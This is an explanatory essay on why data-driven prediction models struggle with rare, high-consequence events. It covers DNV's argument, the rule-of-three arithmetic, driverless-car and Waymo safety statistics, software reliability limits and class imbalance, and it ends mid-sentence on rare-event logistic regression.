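# Why data-driven prediction models fail for rare, high-consequence events

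## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

A data-driven model makes predictions from statistical patterns in recorded data rather than from stated physical or causal laws. Online shops use such models to suggest products, search engines use them to rank pages, and factories use them to predict when a machine will need repair. The older alternative in engineering is the physics-based model, in which someone writes down the laws that govern a system, such as the equations of air flow, and computes what follows from them. A data-driven model needs examples instead of such a theory, and it often predicts very well when examples are plentiful and the future is much like the past.

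Data-driven prediction is poorly suited to disasters. Oil-well blowouts and structural collapses are rare, so the records contain few of them, and they often happen because something has changed. DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that checks ships and offshore installations against technical standards), made this argument in a position paper, *AI + Safety* (2018). It concluded that ordinary data-driven methods are inappropriate for decisions about rare and unwanted scenarios.

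### How a model learns, and what its test score is worth

Suppose the operator of a gas plant wants early warning of compressor failures. For each week, the plant's records contain measurements *x* (temperature, vibration, pressure) and an outcome *y*, which is whether the compressor failed the following week. In training, an algorithm searches for a function *h* whose prediction *h*(*x*) is close to *y*, as measured by a numerical penalty for errors. The algorithm works without any explanation of why compressors fail and keeps whatever pattern lowers the penalty.

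A flexible enough function can memorise its training examples, noise included, so a good fit to them is little evidence that it will predict new ones well. The usual safeguard is to train the model on some of the examples and test it on the rest. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) describe the minimum version of this, in which the test set comes from the same time and conditions as the training data and may be a random subset. This helps assess internal validity, the strength of a relationship within a given sample. External validity concerns whether, for example, a model that works for the residents of one city will work in another, and the direct way to find out is to test it on data from the other city.

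A random test set resembles the record it was drawn from. If the plant's record has no week colder than −20 °C, the test set has none either, so a high score is no evidence of how the model will perform in colder weeks. Events that are rare in the record also have little effect on the score. Suppose the operator has 10,000 weekly records, including 5 failures, and randomly holds back 2,000 for testing. On average, the test set will contain one failure. A model that always predicts no failure would then score 99.95%, even though it can never predict a failure.

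### Why one miss can outweigh thousands of hits

That score is misleading because it counts every error alike, whereas engineers commonly define risk by both how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by DNV for the Norwegian offshore regulator, includes a typical risk matrix, a grid that rates each combination of probability and severity as low, medium or high risk. High risk is normally unacceptable. DNV adopts the International Organization for Standardization's definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a system may be considered safe even if terrible outcomes are possible, provided that they are improbable enough.

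The simplest measure of risk is expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its cost. A more accurate model can have a higher expected loss. In an invented example, one of 100,000 predictions concerns a real disaster that would cost €1 billion, and each unnecessary inspection costs €1,000. A model that never raises an alarm is right 99.999% of the time, but it misses the disaster and so costs €1 billion. A model that catches the disaster but raises a false alarm in 5% of routine cases is right only 95% of the time and costs about €5 million, or 1/200 as much.

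DNV argues that 99% accuracy may mean nothing if the remaining 1% contains the severe cases. In advertising or film recommendations, a wrong guess does almost no harm and small gains add up over millions of customers, so the kind of model that works well there can be a liability on a drilling rig.

But calculating expected loss requires a probability, which nobody has for a rare event. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the Norwegian regulator, Havtil, report that the country's petroleum regulations since 2015 have defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty around them. They argue that a narrow focus on probability and consequence presumes fairly stable and well-known processes, for which past incident reports are a good guide. So a safety decision can depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the past even before anyone has trained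 a model.

### The argument in steps

The core of the case takes DNV only a few sentences, and it reduces to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A data-driven model makes valid predictions only if future cases are stable with respect to the data that trained it.
2. Data on high-consequence events are scarce.
3. Therefore ordinary data-driven methods are inappropriate for decisions about rare, unwanted scenarios.

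The inference is incomplete as stated, because neither premise covers how many examples a model needs or how serious an error would be. DNV addresses both nearby in the text, saying that accurate prediction requires enough relevant data from the data-generating process (whatever in the world produces the observations, including people, machines and rules), and that stability becomes the main concern when a wrong prediction would have seriously unwanted consequences. With those two additions, the conclusion follows well enough.

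The two premises are independent. If a platform never changed but its logs contained only two blowouts, a model would still have almost nothing to learn from. A refinery might have thousands of recorded valve failures, but if they all happened before a complete rebuild, they describe a plant that no longer exists. Anyone who answers one premise, by pooling failure records across companies or by showing that a plant has stayed the same, still has to answer the other.

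The conclusion is that data-driven models are "inappropriate" for these events, not that their predictions are "wrong". A model may be right about a case unlike anything in its training data, through luck or because the difference happens not to matter. The objection is that the decision-maker has no good reason beforehand to rely on it. Requiring such a reason seems correct for a decision that could kill people.

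DNV cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who wrote in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that Big Data processes "codify the past". Her examples are loans, parole and the grading of teachers, where models that learned from a discriminatory history reinforced it. Lack of data was hardly the problem in these cases, so her argument supports the first premise but does little for the second, which comes from industrial experience. When the company, then called DNV GL, announced the paper in *Can we trust artificial intelligence to keep the oil and gas industry safe?* (2018), it said that major incidents in oil and gas are fortunately scarce, so there is not enough failure data.

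A conference paper from the same year by Agrell, Eldevik and colleagues adds that most machine learning finds correlations, which are a poor guide to what will happen when someone intervenes. Alarms may go off more often in the weeks before an accident, but switching off the alarms would not prevent the accident. A safety engineer wants to know which measure would change the outcome, and a model could forecast accidents well without containing that information.

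The conclusion applies only to "ordinary" data-driven models. DNV doesn't quite define the word, but it probably means a model fitted to the record alone, with no physical knowledge built in, that returns a best guess without estimating its own uncertainty. DNV wants data-driven and causal models combined. It accepts that a data-driven model might be enough where the consequences of an error are trivial, or where there are extensive records that include failures and the system will run well within the limits of those records.

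DNV has a commercial interest in the argument that data alone cannot establish safety. It sells assurance, meaning independent checks that a system is fit for use, and audits companies that build AI systems through its paid *AI vendor capability assessment*. This interest doesn't make either premise false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, especially since the 2018 paper relies on reasoning and worked illustrations rather than trials with real accident data.

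The regulator's agreement adds little independent support because it relies on a DNV study. In that study, Markussen and colleagues (2024) restated the scarcity premise, saying that operators often have masses of data on normal running but too little on the accident and fault states they most want to predict. They added that a system may raise no alarm when it meets a rare situation outside its training. Lootz and colleagues then repeated the point about missing data on rare incidents, citing the DNV study. DNV has since shifted its emphasis. In a press release on its newer research, DNV (2026) presents established assurance methods as a sound starting point for AI, provided that checking continues for as long as the system is in use.

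### Golf on the Moon

DNV illustrates its argument with a golf tournament. In one round, 156 players each play 18 holes, taking about three strokes per hole excluding putts, for a total of roughly 8,500 shots. DNV generated synthetic data for these shots. A data-driven caddie trained on such data would be good at its usual task of recommending a club based on the remaining distance. But the next tournament takes place on the Moon, where the only relevant record is of a shot by the astronaut Alan Shepard in 1971.

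More shots from Earth would not help, however many millions the caddie collected. Gravity and air density have practically the same values in all of them, and no statistical method can estimate the effect of something that never varied. A physicist has no such difficulty, because the flight of a ball follows from a short equation:

*m* · d**v**/d*t* = **F**_drag + **F**_lift + *m***g**

Here *m* is the mass of the ball, **v** its velocity and **g** the pull of gravity. Drag and lift both depend on air density. On Earth, a club with a steeply angled face (a pitching wedge, say) gives the ball a high launch and a lot of backspin, which produces lift and slows the ball's forward motion, so the longest shots come from clubs with a low launch and little spin. On the Moon there is practically no air. Drag and lift vanish, spin no longer matters, and over level ground the equation shrinks to the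 schoolbook formula for the distance travelled:

*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

The distance *R* now depends only on launch speed *v*, launch angle *θ* and gravity *g*, and it is greatest at 45°. At equal speed, a ball launched at 25° flies more than twice as far as one launched at 10°. In the example, the Earth ranking of clubs by distance is therefore reversed on the Moon, where the pitching wedge goes from the shortest-hitting club to the longest.

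DNV adjusted the clubs for similar swing velocities, but golfers hit the ball much faster with a driver than with a wedge. Distance grows with the square of launch speed, so with the two angles above, a driver that launched the ball one and a half times as fast as the wedge would roughly cancel the wedge's advantage. The reversal therefore depends partly on the adjustment. The lesson doesn't, because someone with the equation can work out which club hits the ball farther under either assumption, which is impossible from the 8,500 shots alone.

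The golf example shows the first premise failing very clearly, but it has little to do with the second, since golf shots are common and a badly chosen club hurts nobody. The physics of a golf shot is also simple and well established. DNV limits its discussion to problems for which causal knowledge is available at least in principle, and many accidents may not qualify, especially those that depend on what people do under pressure.

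### Two meanings of "stability"

DNV cites Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, for the word "stability". Yu proposed predictability, computability and stability as three principles for data science. Predictability means checking a model's predictions against reality, and computability means that the calculation is feasible. Yu mostly uses "stability" in a different sense from the one DNV needs.

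Yu and Kumbier define stability as acceptable consistency of a result under appropriate changes to the data or the model. An analyst with a result *T*(*D*, *λ*), which depends on a data set *D* and a method *λ*, varies both within reason and checks how much *T* changes. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) gives examples of reasonable changes, such as cleaning the data differently or using another learning algorithm. A conclusion that depends on who cleaned the data is therefore unstable in Yu's sense. In the paper's case study, students on a graduate course each cleaned the same medical data set, with guidance from a clinician. Their choices differed widely, and the performance of the resulting models varied about as much as it did when the researchers randomly resampled each student's cleaned data.

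DNV uses "stability" in a different sense, to mean that future cases must come from the same process as the training data. This meaning was already present in Yu's work. In the abstract of her talk *Three Principles of Data Science*, Yu (2017) wrote that good prediction "implicitly assumes stability between past and future", and in the next sentence she turned to stability under changes to data and model. Yu and Kumbier likewise mention that researchers who use data to guide later decisions assume that the data will still be relevant. However, Yu's methods mainly address stability under changes to data and model, while DNV's argument depends on stability between past and future.

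A model can pass Yu's test and fail DNV's. In the golf example, an analyst could drop a random third of the shots, remove the obvious mishits, or swap one learning algorithm for another, and the driver would still go farthest in every version of the analysis. That result is very stable, but it offers no guidance on the Moon, because every version used shots from Earth. Yu's test would expose the problem only if the analyst could include data from other conditions. Rewolinski and Yu recommend this in one of their examples, replacing a British biobank (a large store of health data) with a Japanese one, but no comparable data exist for a disaster that has not happened yet.

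A result can also be unstable in Yu's sense even if the compressor never changes. In the compressor log with 5 failures in 10,000 weeks, leaving out a random fifth of the weeks may leave 3 failures, which lowers the estimated failure rate by a quarter. Her test is therefore fairly good at revealing that failures are scarce, unless the log contains none. Every resample then gives a rate of zero, and the analysis looks perfectly stable again.

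### Three kinds of missing event

The phrase "rare, unwanted scenarios" covers events that are missing from the data in different ways, and the two premises do not apply equally to all of them.

Recorded rare events are those that appear in the data, but only a few times. Examples from Norway's offshore industry are hydrocarbon leaks and well-control incidents, in which the crew loses control of the pressure in a well. Lootz and colleagues describe how the regulator has tracked the number and severity of such precursors since 1999. If the equipment and the way people work stay much the same, the first premise holds for these events, and the difficulty is that there are few of them to count.

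An unseen extreme is an event stronger or rarer than any in the data, produced by a known mechanism. DNV lists extreme storms among the situations outside normal operation that an offshore wind turbine must survive. Suppose the strongest gust on record at a site is 45 metres per second and a storm brings one of 55. The force of wind still grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the load is about 50% larger than any in the model's training data. The model has to extrapolate, or predict outside the range of that data. The golf shot on the Moon is closest to this kind of event, because it obeys the same law of motion as a shot on Earth, but with values that no tournament on Earth could produce.

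New-mechanism events have a cause, or combination of causes, that the data do not contain. DNV gives the example of the first flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket in February 2018. The engineers could not fully test the whole system beforehand, so they relied on simulations and experience with similar rockets. Both side boosters landed safely. The core booster missed its landing ship by 90 metres and crashed into the sea because, as Elon Musk explained six days later, it had too little ignition fluid left to relight two of its engines. Running out of fluid is a well-understood problem, and an engineer who had budgeted for every relight might have foreseen it. But it was new relative to the flight records, which are all that a purely data-driven model has. More years of data would add more leaks and might eventually include the 55-metre gust, but data from earlier rockets could not include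 a flight of Falcon Heavy.

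## How many observations does it take to measure a rare risk?

For events that have already happened a few times, such as gas leaks, the obvious remedy is to keep records for longer. How much longer depends almost entirely on the number of failures recorded, rather than the number of routine hours. This applies to any method that estimates a risk by counting how often the event has happened.

### A record with no failures

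Suppose a group of compressors has run for a total of 10,000 weeks without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but the machines can still fail. A more useful figure is how high the true rate could be before a record with no failures became surprising.

Let *p* be the probability of a failure in one week, and assume that *p* stays the same and that the weeks are independent. The probability of *n* weeks without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

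(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is practically −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 10,000 weeks without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the weekly failure rate, or one failure every 64 years. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many weeks would be less than one in twenty. To halve the bound, the operator needs a failure-free record twice as long, and a claim of less than one failure in a million weeks requires 3 million weeks without one.

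### A record with a few failures

Now take the log with 5 failures in 10,000 weeks. If the failures are independent, their number varies by chance around an average of *np*, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error of the estimated rate:

√(*np*) / *np* = 1/√(*np*)

The relative standard error of an estimated failure rate is one over the square root of the expected number of failures. With 5 failures the error is about 45%, and getting it down to 10% takes 100. Five failures in a million weeks would give a much lower rate than five in 10,000 weeks, but the relative error would be the same. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. For 5 failures in 10,000 weeks, it runs from 1.6 to 11.7 failures per 10,000 weeks, so the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest.

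Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, derive the same limit for road crashes from Fisher information, which measures how well data distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the Fisher information is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 1/*p* when *p* is small. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard theorem, implies that the variance of any unbiased estimate from *N* independent outcomes is at least about *p*/*N*, so the estimate's relative error is at least about 1/√(*Np*). Li and colleagues put the probability of a crash at between one in a billion and one in a million per time step, so a relative error of 10% requires between 100 million and 100 billion time steps.

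The formula is the same as the old counting rule, but the derivation shows that it holds for every unbiased estimator. A better algorithm cannot extract more information from crash outcomes alone, and one that appears to do so is relying on an extra assumption. Li and colleagues also point out that a crash depends on factors the data often omit, such as the driver's attention or the state of the road surface, so the speeds and distances a sensor records only roughly indicate how dangerous a particular scene was.

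Their remedy is to add near misses to the data. If near misses occur at a rate α, the relative error falls to 1/√(*N*(*p* + α)), which is far smaller. However, this is the error for the combined rate of crashes and near misses. Estimating the crash rate alone requires knowing what fraction of dangerous scenes end in a crash, and the record has few crashes from which to estimate that fraction.

All of this applies to estimating a single rate, but a predictive model has to distinguish dangerous conditions from safe ones. If 100 failures are spread evenly over ten operating conditions, each condition has ten failures, and the error in each condition's estimated rate is about 32%. Treating some conditions as similar can reduce this error, but the model's accuracy then also depends on whether they are similar.

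### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Road deaths are a good test of the arithmetic because the death rate for human drivers is well known. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to that of American drivers. They used the figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

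| What the driving has to establish, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

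The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For an estimate within 20%, Kalra and Paddock needed (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The bottom row adds the requirement of an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a smaller improvement takes much more driving, 215 billion miles for a car only 5% safer than human drivers.

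A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

The estimate of centuries depends on using only 100 cars. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system safety mailing list, a contributor correctly calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The measurement would still require observing 96 deaths, only sooner, and driving 100,000 cars on public roads is hardly a test before release. The same contributor accepted the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

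### What Waymo's record can settle

A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its *Safety Impact* page compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The approximate crash counts below follow from its published percentages.

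| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

With 183 injury crashes, the relative error of Waymo's rate is about 7%, and with 80 airbag crashes it is about 11%. Chance cannot explain differences of 82%. Three serious-injury crashes are far too few to measure a rate, since the 95% range for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a factor of 14. But human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and even 8.8 is only 15% of that. The data therefore show that Waymo's serious-injury rate is much lower, but not by exactly how much. Establishing a difference this large takes far fewer events than establishing the 20% improvement in Kalra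 and Paddock's table.

Waymo's staff published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the total was 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer figures use the same methods, and Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, so outsiders can check them.

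In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. The reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports, but the institute counted a wider range of crashes.

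Waymo's data do not yet show whether its cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. Its total is almost exactly the 275 million miles given by the rule of three, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One happened in Dallas in August, outside the five cities and after the end of the data. Counting the other two regardless of fault, as Waymo does for injuries, gives a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% range from about 0.09 to 2.7. The national human rate is well within that range, whether one uses 1.09 for 2013 or the 1.26 that Li and colleagues give for 2023.

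This comparison is crude because the national rate includes motorways and country roads and counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. Even with a better benchmark, Waymo's two events would be too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because its mileage is still too low for statistical significance.

Even the well-measured rates apply only to the kind of driving in which they were measured. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its five cities have no appreciable snowfall. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the current data reflect limited operating conditions. The rates might not hold under other conditions because of distribution shift, a difference between the process that produced the data and the one in which the system is used. More miles on the same streets would not show whether the rates hold elsewhere.

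### One failure in a billion hours

Some engineering targets are far beyond even this. In civil aviation, the usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired a National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹. It matters a good deal whether that rate is per decision or per hour. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so one error per billion decisions would mean an error about every 28,000 hours.

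By the rule of three, a system must run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure before we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined a popular way around the problem: having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, so a few thousand hours of testing per version seem to be enough.

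Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can demonstrate that the versions fail independently. If only one failure in 1,000 comes from a mistake that all three teams made, the versions fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times the calculated rate. Detecting such shared failures requires testing the whole system for millions of hours, and confirming that they occur only once in a billion hours would again require billions of hours of testing.

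Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who has no prior opinion about a system and has watched it run for *t* hours without failing can give it only about even odds of running for another *t* hours. If every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of surviving *s* more hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. A year without failure is therefore a reason to expect another, but almost no evidence about whether the system would survive the next hundred thousand years.

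### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually has a prior opinion, for example because the engineers used a rigorous method or a similar system has run well for years. The assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine this knowledge with the test record, but that normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly give one for rates near one in a billion.

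Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues at City, University of London helped to develop, gets by with less. The assessor commits to one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever complete set of probabilities agrees with them and gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the assessor has a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants a confidence *C* that it is below a higher limit *b*. In the worst case, the whole of θ sits exactly at ε and the rest sits just above *b*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. After *n* miles or hours without failure, the confidence is

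*C* = θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*bn*)]

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*b* − ε)

Suppose an assessor is initially 90% confident that a driverless car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of a human driver's. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs about 76 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million. If the assessor is initially only 50% confident, the requirement is 300 million miles, so the weaker prior does not reduce the mileage needed.

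The same 90% confidence in a tenfold margin cuts the testing needed for the aviation target from 3 billion hours to 830 million, which is still about 95,000 years. An assessor who started out 95% confident would need no testing, because that already meets the required level of confidence. The conclusion would then be the prior itself, and the assessor would have to justify the 95%. It could come from an earlier version's record, which is subject to the rule of three, or from expert judgement about rates that no expert has been able to check.

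If a failure occurs during the test, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. This is because the least favourable assumption is then that all of the favourable 90% probability was on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure has disproved. To avoid this, the assessor also has to commit to a lowest believable rate.

### Why records contain too few disasters

The arithmetic so far depends on the record being a fair sample of what happens. Disaster records usually aren't, and the distortions mostly make the danger look smaller.

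Short records are misleading even when they are accurate. Suppose a plant has an explosion once a century on average, and each explosion costs €1 billion. Its expected loss is €10 million a year. A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no explosion and so showing no loss. The other 18% of records show a loss of at least €50 million a year. The estimates are right on average across many plants, but most plants have a record that makes them look safe.

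Even large studies can record too few miles to measure the risk of a fatal crash. SHRP 2, an American study that fitted instruments to the cars of about 3,100 volunteers, recorded 33 million miles of ordinary driving. At the national fatality rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about a third of one. Li and colleagues report that the study captured one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor.

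Prevention also removes the most informative events from the data. Suppose a compressor vibrates strongly in 50 weeks. Engineers shut it down in 45 of them, and it fails in 3 of the remaining 5. The log now contains 3 failures in 50 weeks of strong vibration, or 6%, although the rate without a shutdown was 60%. A model trained on this log, with no record of why the machine stopped, would treat strong vibration as a mild warning. Relaxing the shutdown rule on that basis would lead to more failures. The log understates the risk further as engineers prevent more of the failures.

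Incomplete reporting adds an error that collecting more data does not remove. Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police, and it raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%, which would still support the conclusion that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The same conclusion would not hold for a car that was only 20% safer, because the uncertainty about reporting would be larger than the effect. In industry, the bias can change direction between companies, because a plant that logs every small leak looks more dangerous than a neighbour that logs only the large ones.

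The risk can also change while it is being measured. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which Kalra and Paddock attribute largely to better vehicle design, so the human benchmark became harder to beat. Software changes much faster. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions because splitting them would reduce statistical power. In July 2026, it announced that it had begun driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

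From April through June 2026, the fleet added about 51 million miles. At that pace, a single version would have to run unchanged for 16 months without a fatal crash to satisfy the rule of three for deaths. An update might well make the cars safer, but miles driven before it are not evidence that it did. Waymo therefore assesses each new version separately before release, using methods that do not require waiting for crashes.

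## Why do models trained on plentiful data still miss rare cases?

A model trained on plentiful data can still miss the next disaster because routine cases have far more influence on what it learns. This problem, called class imbalance, depends on the proportion of disasters in the record, not their number. If one case in 100,000 is a disaster, a billion cases contain about 10,000 disasters. That is enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 1%, but routine cases still outnumber disasters by about 100,000 to one.

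### What average error rewards

Training normally minimises the average error over all cases. If one case in 100,000 is a disaster, a model that always predicts "no disaster" is 99.999% accurate, and a perfect model would be only 0.001 percentage points more accurate.

The same thing happens when a model predicts a quantity. Suppose a driving model is trained to minimise the average distance between its planned path and the path a human driver took. If the plan is 10 metres off in one case in 100,000, fixing that case lowers the average by a tenth of a millimetre. Reducing the error in every routine case by one millimetre lowers the average ten times as much, without making anyone safer.

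A model that always answers "no" to whether a disaster will happen may be choosing the likelier outcome every time. If a warning sign raises the probability of disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, "no" is still the right answer 99 times out of 100. Having the model output a probability and setting a low threshold for the alarm would catch more disasters, but it would also produce more false alarms.

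### Why most alarms are false

A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity raises an alarm in 99% of real disasters and stays silent in 99.9% of routine cases. If ten million cases include 100 disasters, it catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 cases, or about 10,000 times. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms, just under 1%, are genuine.

This percentage is the detector's precision. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, Bayes' theorem gives

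precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the precision, while raising the specificity to 99.99% would bring it to 9%. For half the alarms to be genuine, the specificity would have to reach 99.999%. The detector would then raise about one false alarm per 100,000 routine cases, which is about as often as disasters occur.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still be useful, since it marks cases a thousand times more dangerous than average. A hundred cheap inspections per disaster may be worth the money, but if each alarm means shutting down a platform, operators will soon look for reasons not to do it. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine.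 Those alarms were far more reliable than 1%, but an operator who behaved the same way here would ignore 99 alarms in 100, and the detector's 99% sensitivity would be of little use.

Suicide prediction has this difficulty. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies. Most had good overall accuracy, but their predictions of death by suicide were usually right 1% of the time or less. Newer machine-learning methods have not removed the problem. A 2025 meta-analysis in *PLOS Medicine* by Spittal and colleagues found that more than half of the people who later died by suicide or sought treatment for self-harm had been classed as low risk by such algorithms. A lower threshold would catch more of these people but also raise more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the intervention. A clinician might reasonably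 phone a hundred patients to reach one at real risk, but admitting all of them to hospital against their will would be hard to justify.

### The curse of rarity

Imbalance also interferes with learning. At each step of a neural network's training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how changing the network's parameters would affect its error on each one, and averages the results. This average, the gradient, determines the next small change to the parameters.

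Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rare events make the gradient very noisy. Routine driving contains almost no information about how to avoid a crash, so its contributions to the gradient roughly cancel out over the long run. They don't cancel out within a single batch, and the random remainder can swamp the contribution from a dangerous moment. If one example in a million is safety-critical and each batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 in every 1,000 batches contain no safety-critical examples at all.

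Liu and Feng compare two ways to estimate the gradient from the same examples. One averages every contribution, and the other sets the routine contributions to zero. If ρ is the proportion of critical examples, then under their assumptions both estimates are right on average, but their variances satisfy

Var(all examples) ≥ Var(critical examples only) / ρ

If one example in a million is critical, ordinary training therefore has at least a million times the variance and would need at least a million times as many examples to get an equally steady gradient. The variance bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ.

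The proof assumes that the contributions from routine examples cancel exactly, and that the squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. As the network improves on routine cases, their contributions should shrink, so the factor of a million probably overstates the noise later in training.

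The "curse" also depends on how many variables describe a situation. A crash may require a particular combination of weather, road layout and behaviour by several people, so even 10,000 crashes may include only a few that resemble each other. Liu and Feng say that the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Learning also gets harder as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

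Training only on the critical examples would remove the noise, but someone has to identify them first. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that crashes alone may not be enough, since a model also needs cases in which the car avoided a crash. Discarding the other examples also doesn't add any critical ones, so if one example in a million is critical, a dataset of ten million still contains only ten.

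### What the standard repairs change

Engineers have several standard methods for correcting imbalance, but they have mostly tried them on milder cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) covers 73 datasets and counts an event as "extremely rare" if it makes up less than 1% of the data. An event just under that limit is still almost a thousand times more common than one that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

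In the compressor log with 5 failures in 10,000 weeks, oversampling copies the failures until they are as numerous as the routine weeks, so each one appears 1,999 times. Failures then count as much as routine weeks in training, but if all five happened in summer, the log now contains 9,995 summer failures and none in winter. Undersampling keeps the five failures and only five routine weeks, which discards nearly everything the log contained about normal operation. A third method creates artificial failures by interpolating between real ones, but the midpoint between an overheated bearing and a cracked valve may not correspond to any failure that could happen.

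Reweighting multiplies the penalty for an error on each failure instead of adding copies of the failure to the data. A multiplier of 1,999 gives the same total penalty as 1,999 copies. Both methods make the predicted probability of failure too high, because they train the model as if failures happened in half of all weeks.

Gary King and Langche Zeng, in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), explained how to undo the distortion in logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They were studying wars, where a researcher can save work by collecting every war but only a sample of the peaceful cases. If τ is the true proportion of events and *ȳ* the proportion in the sample, the model's constant term *b*₀ becomes

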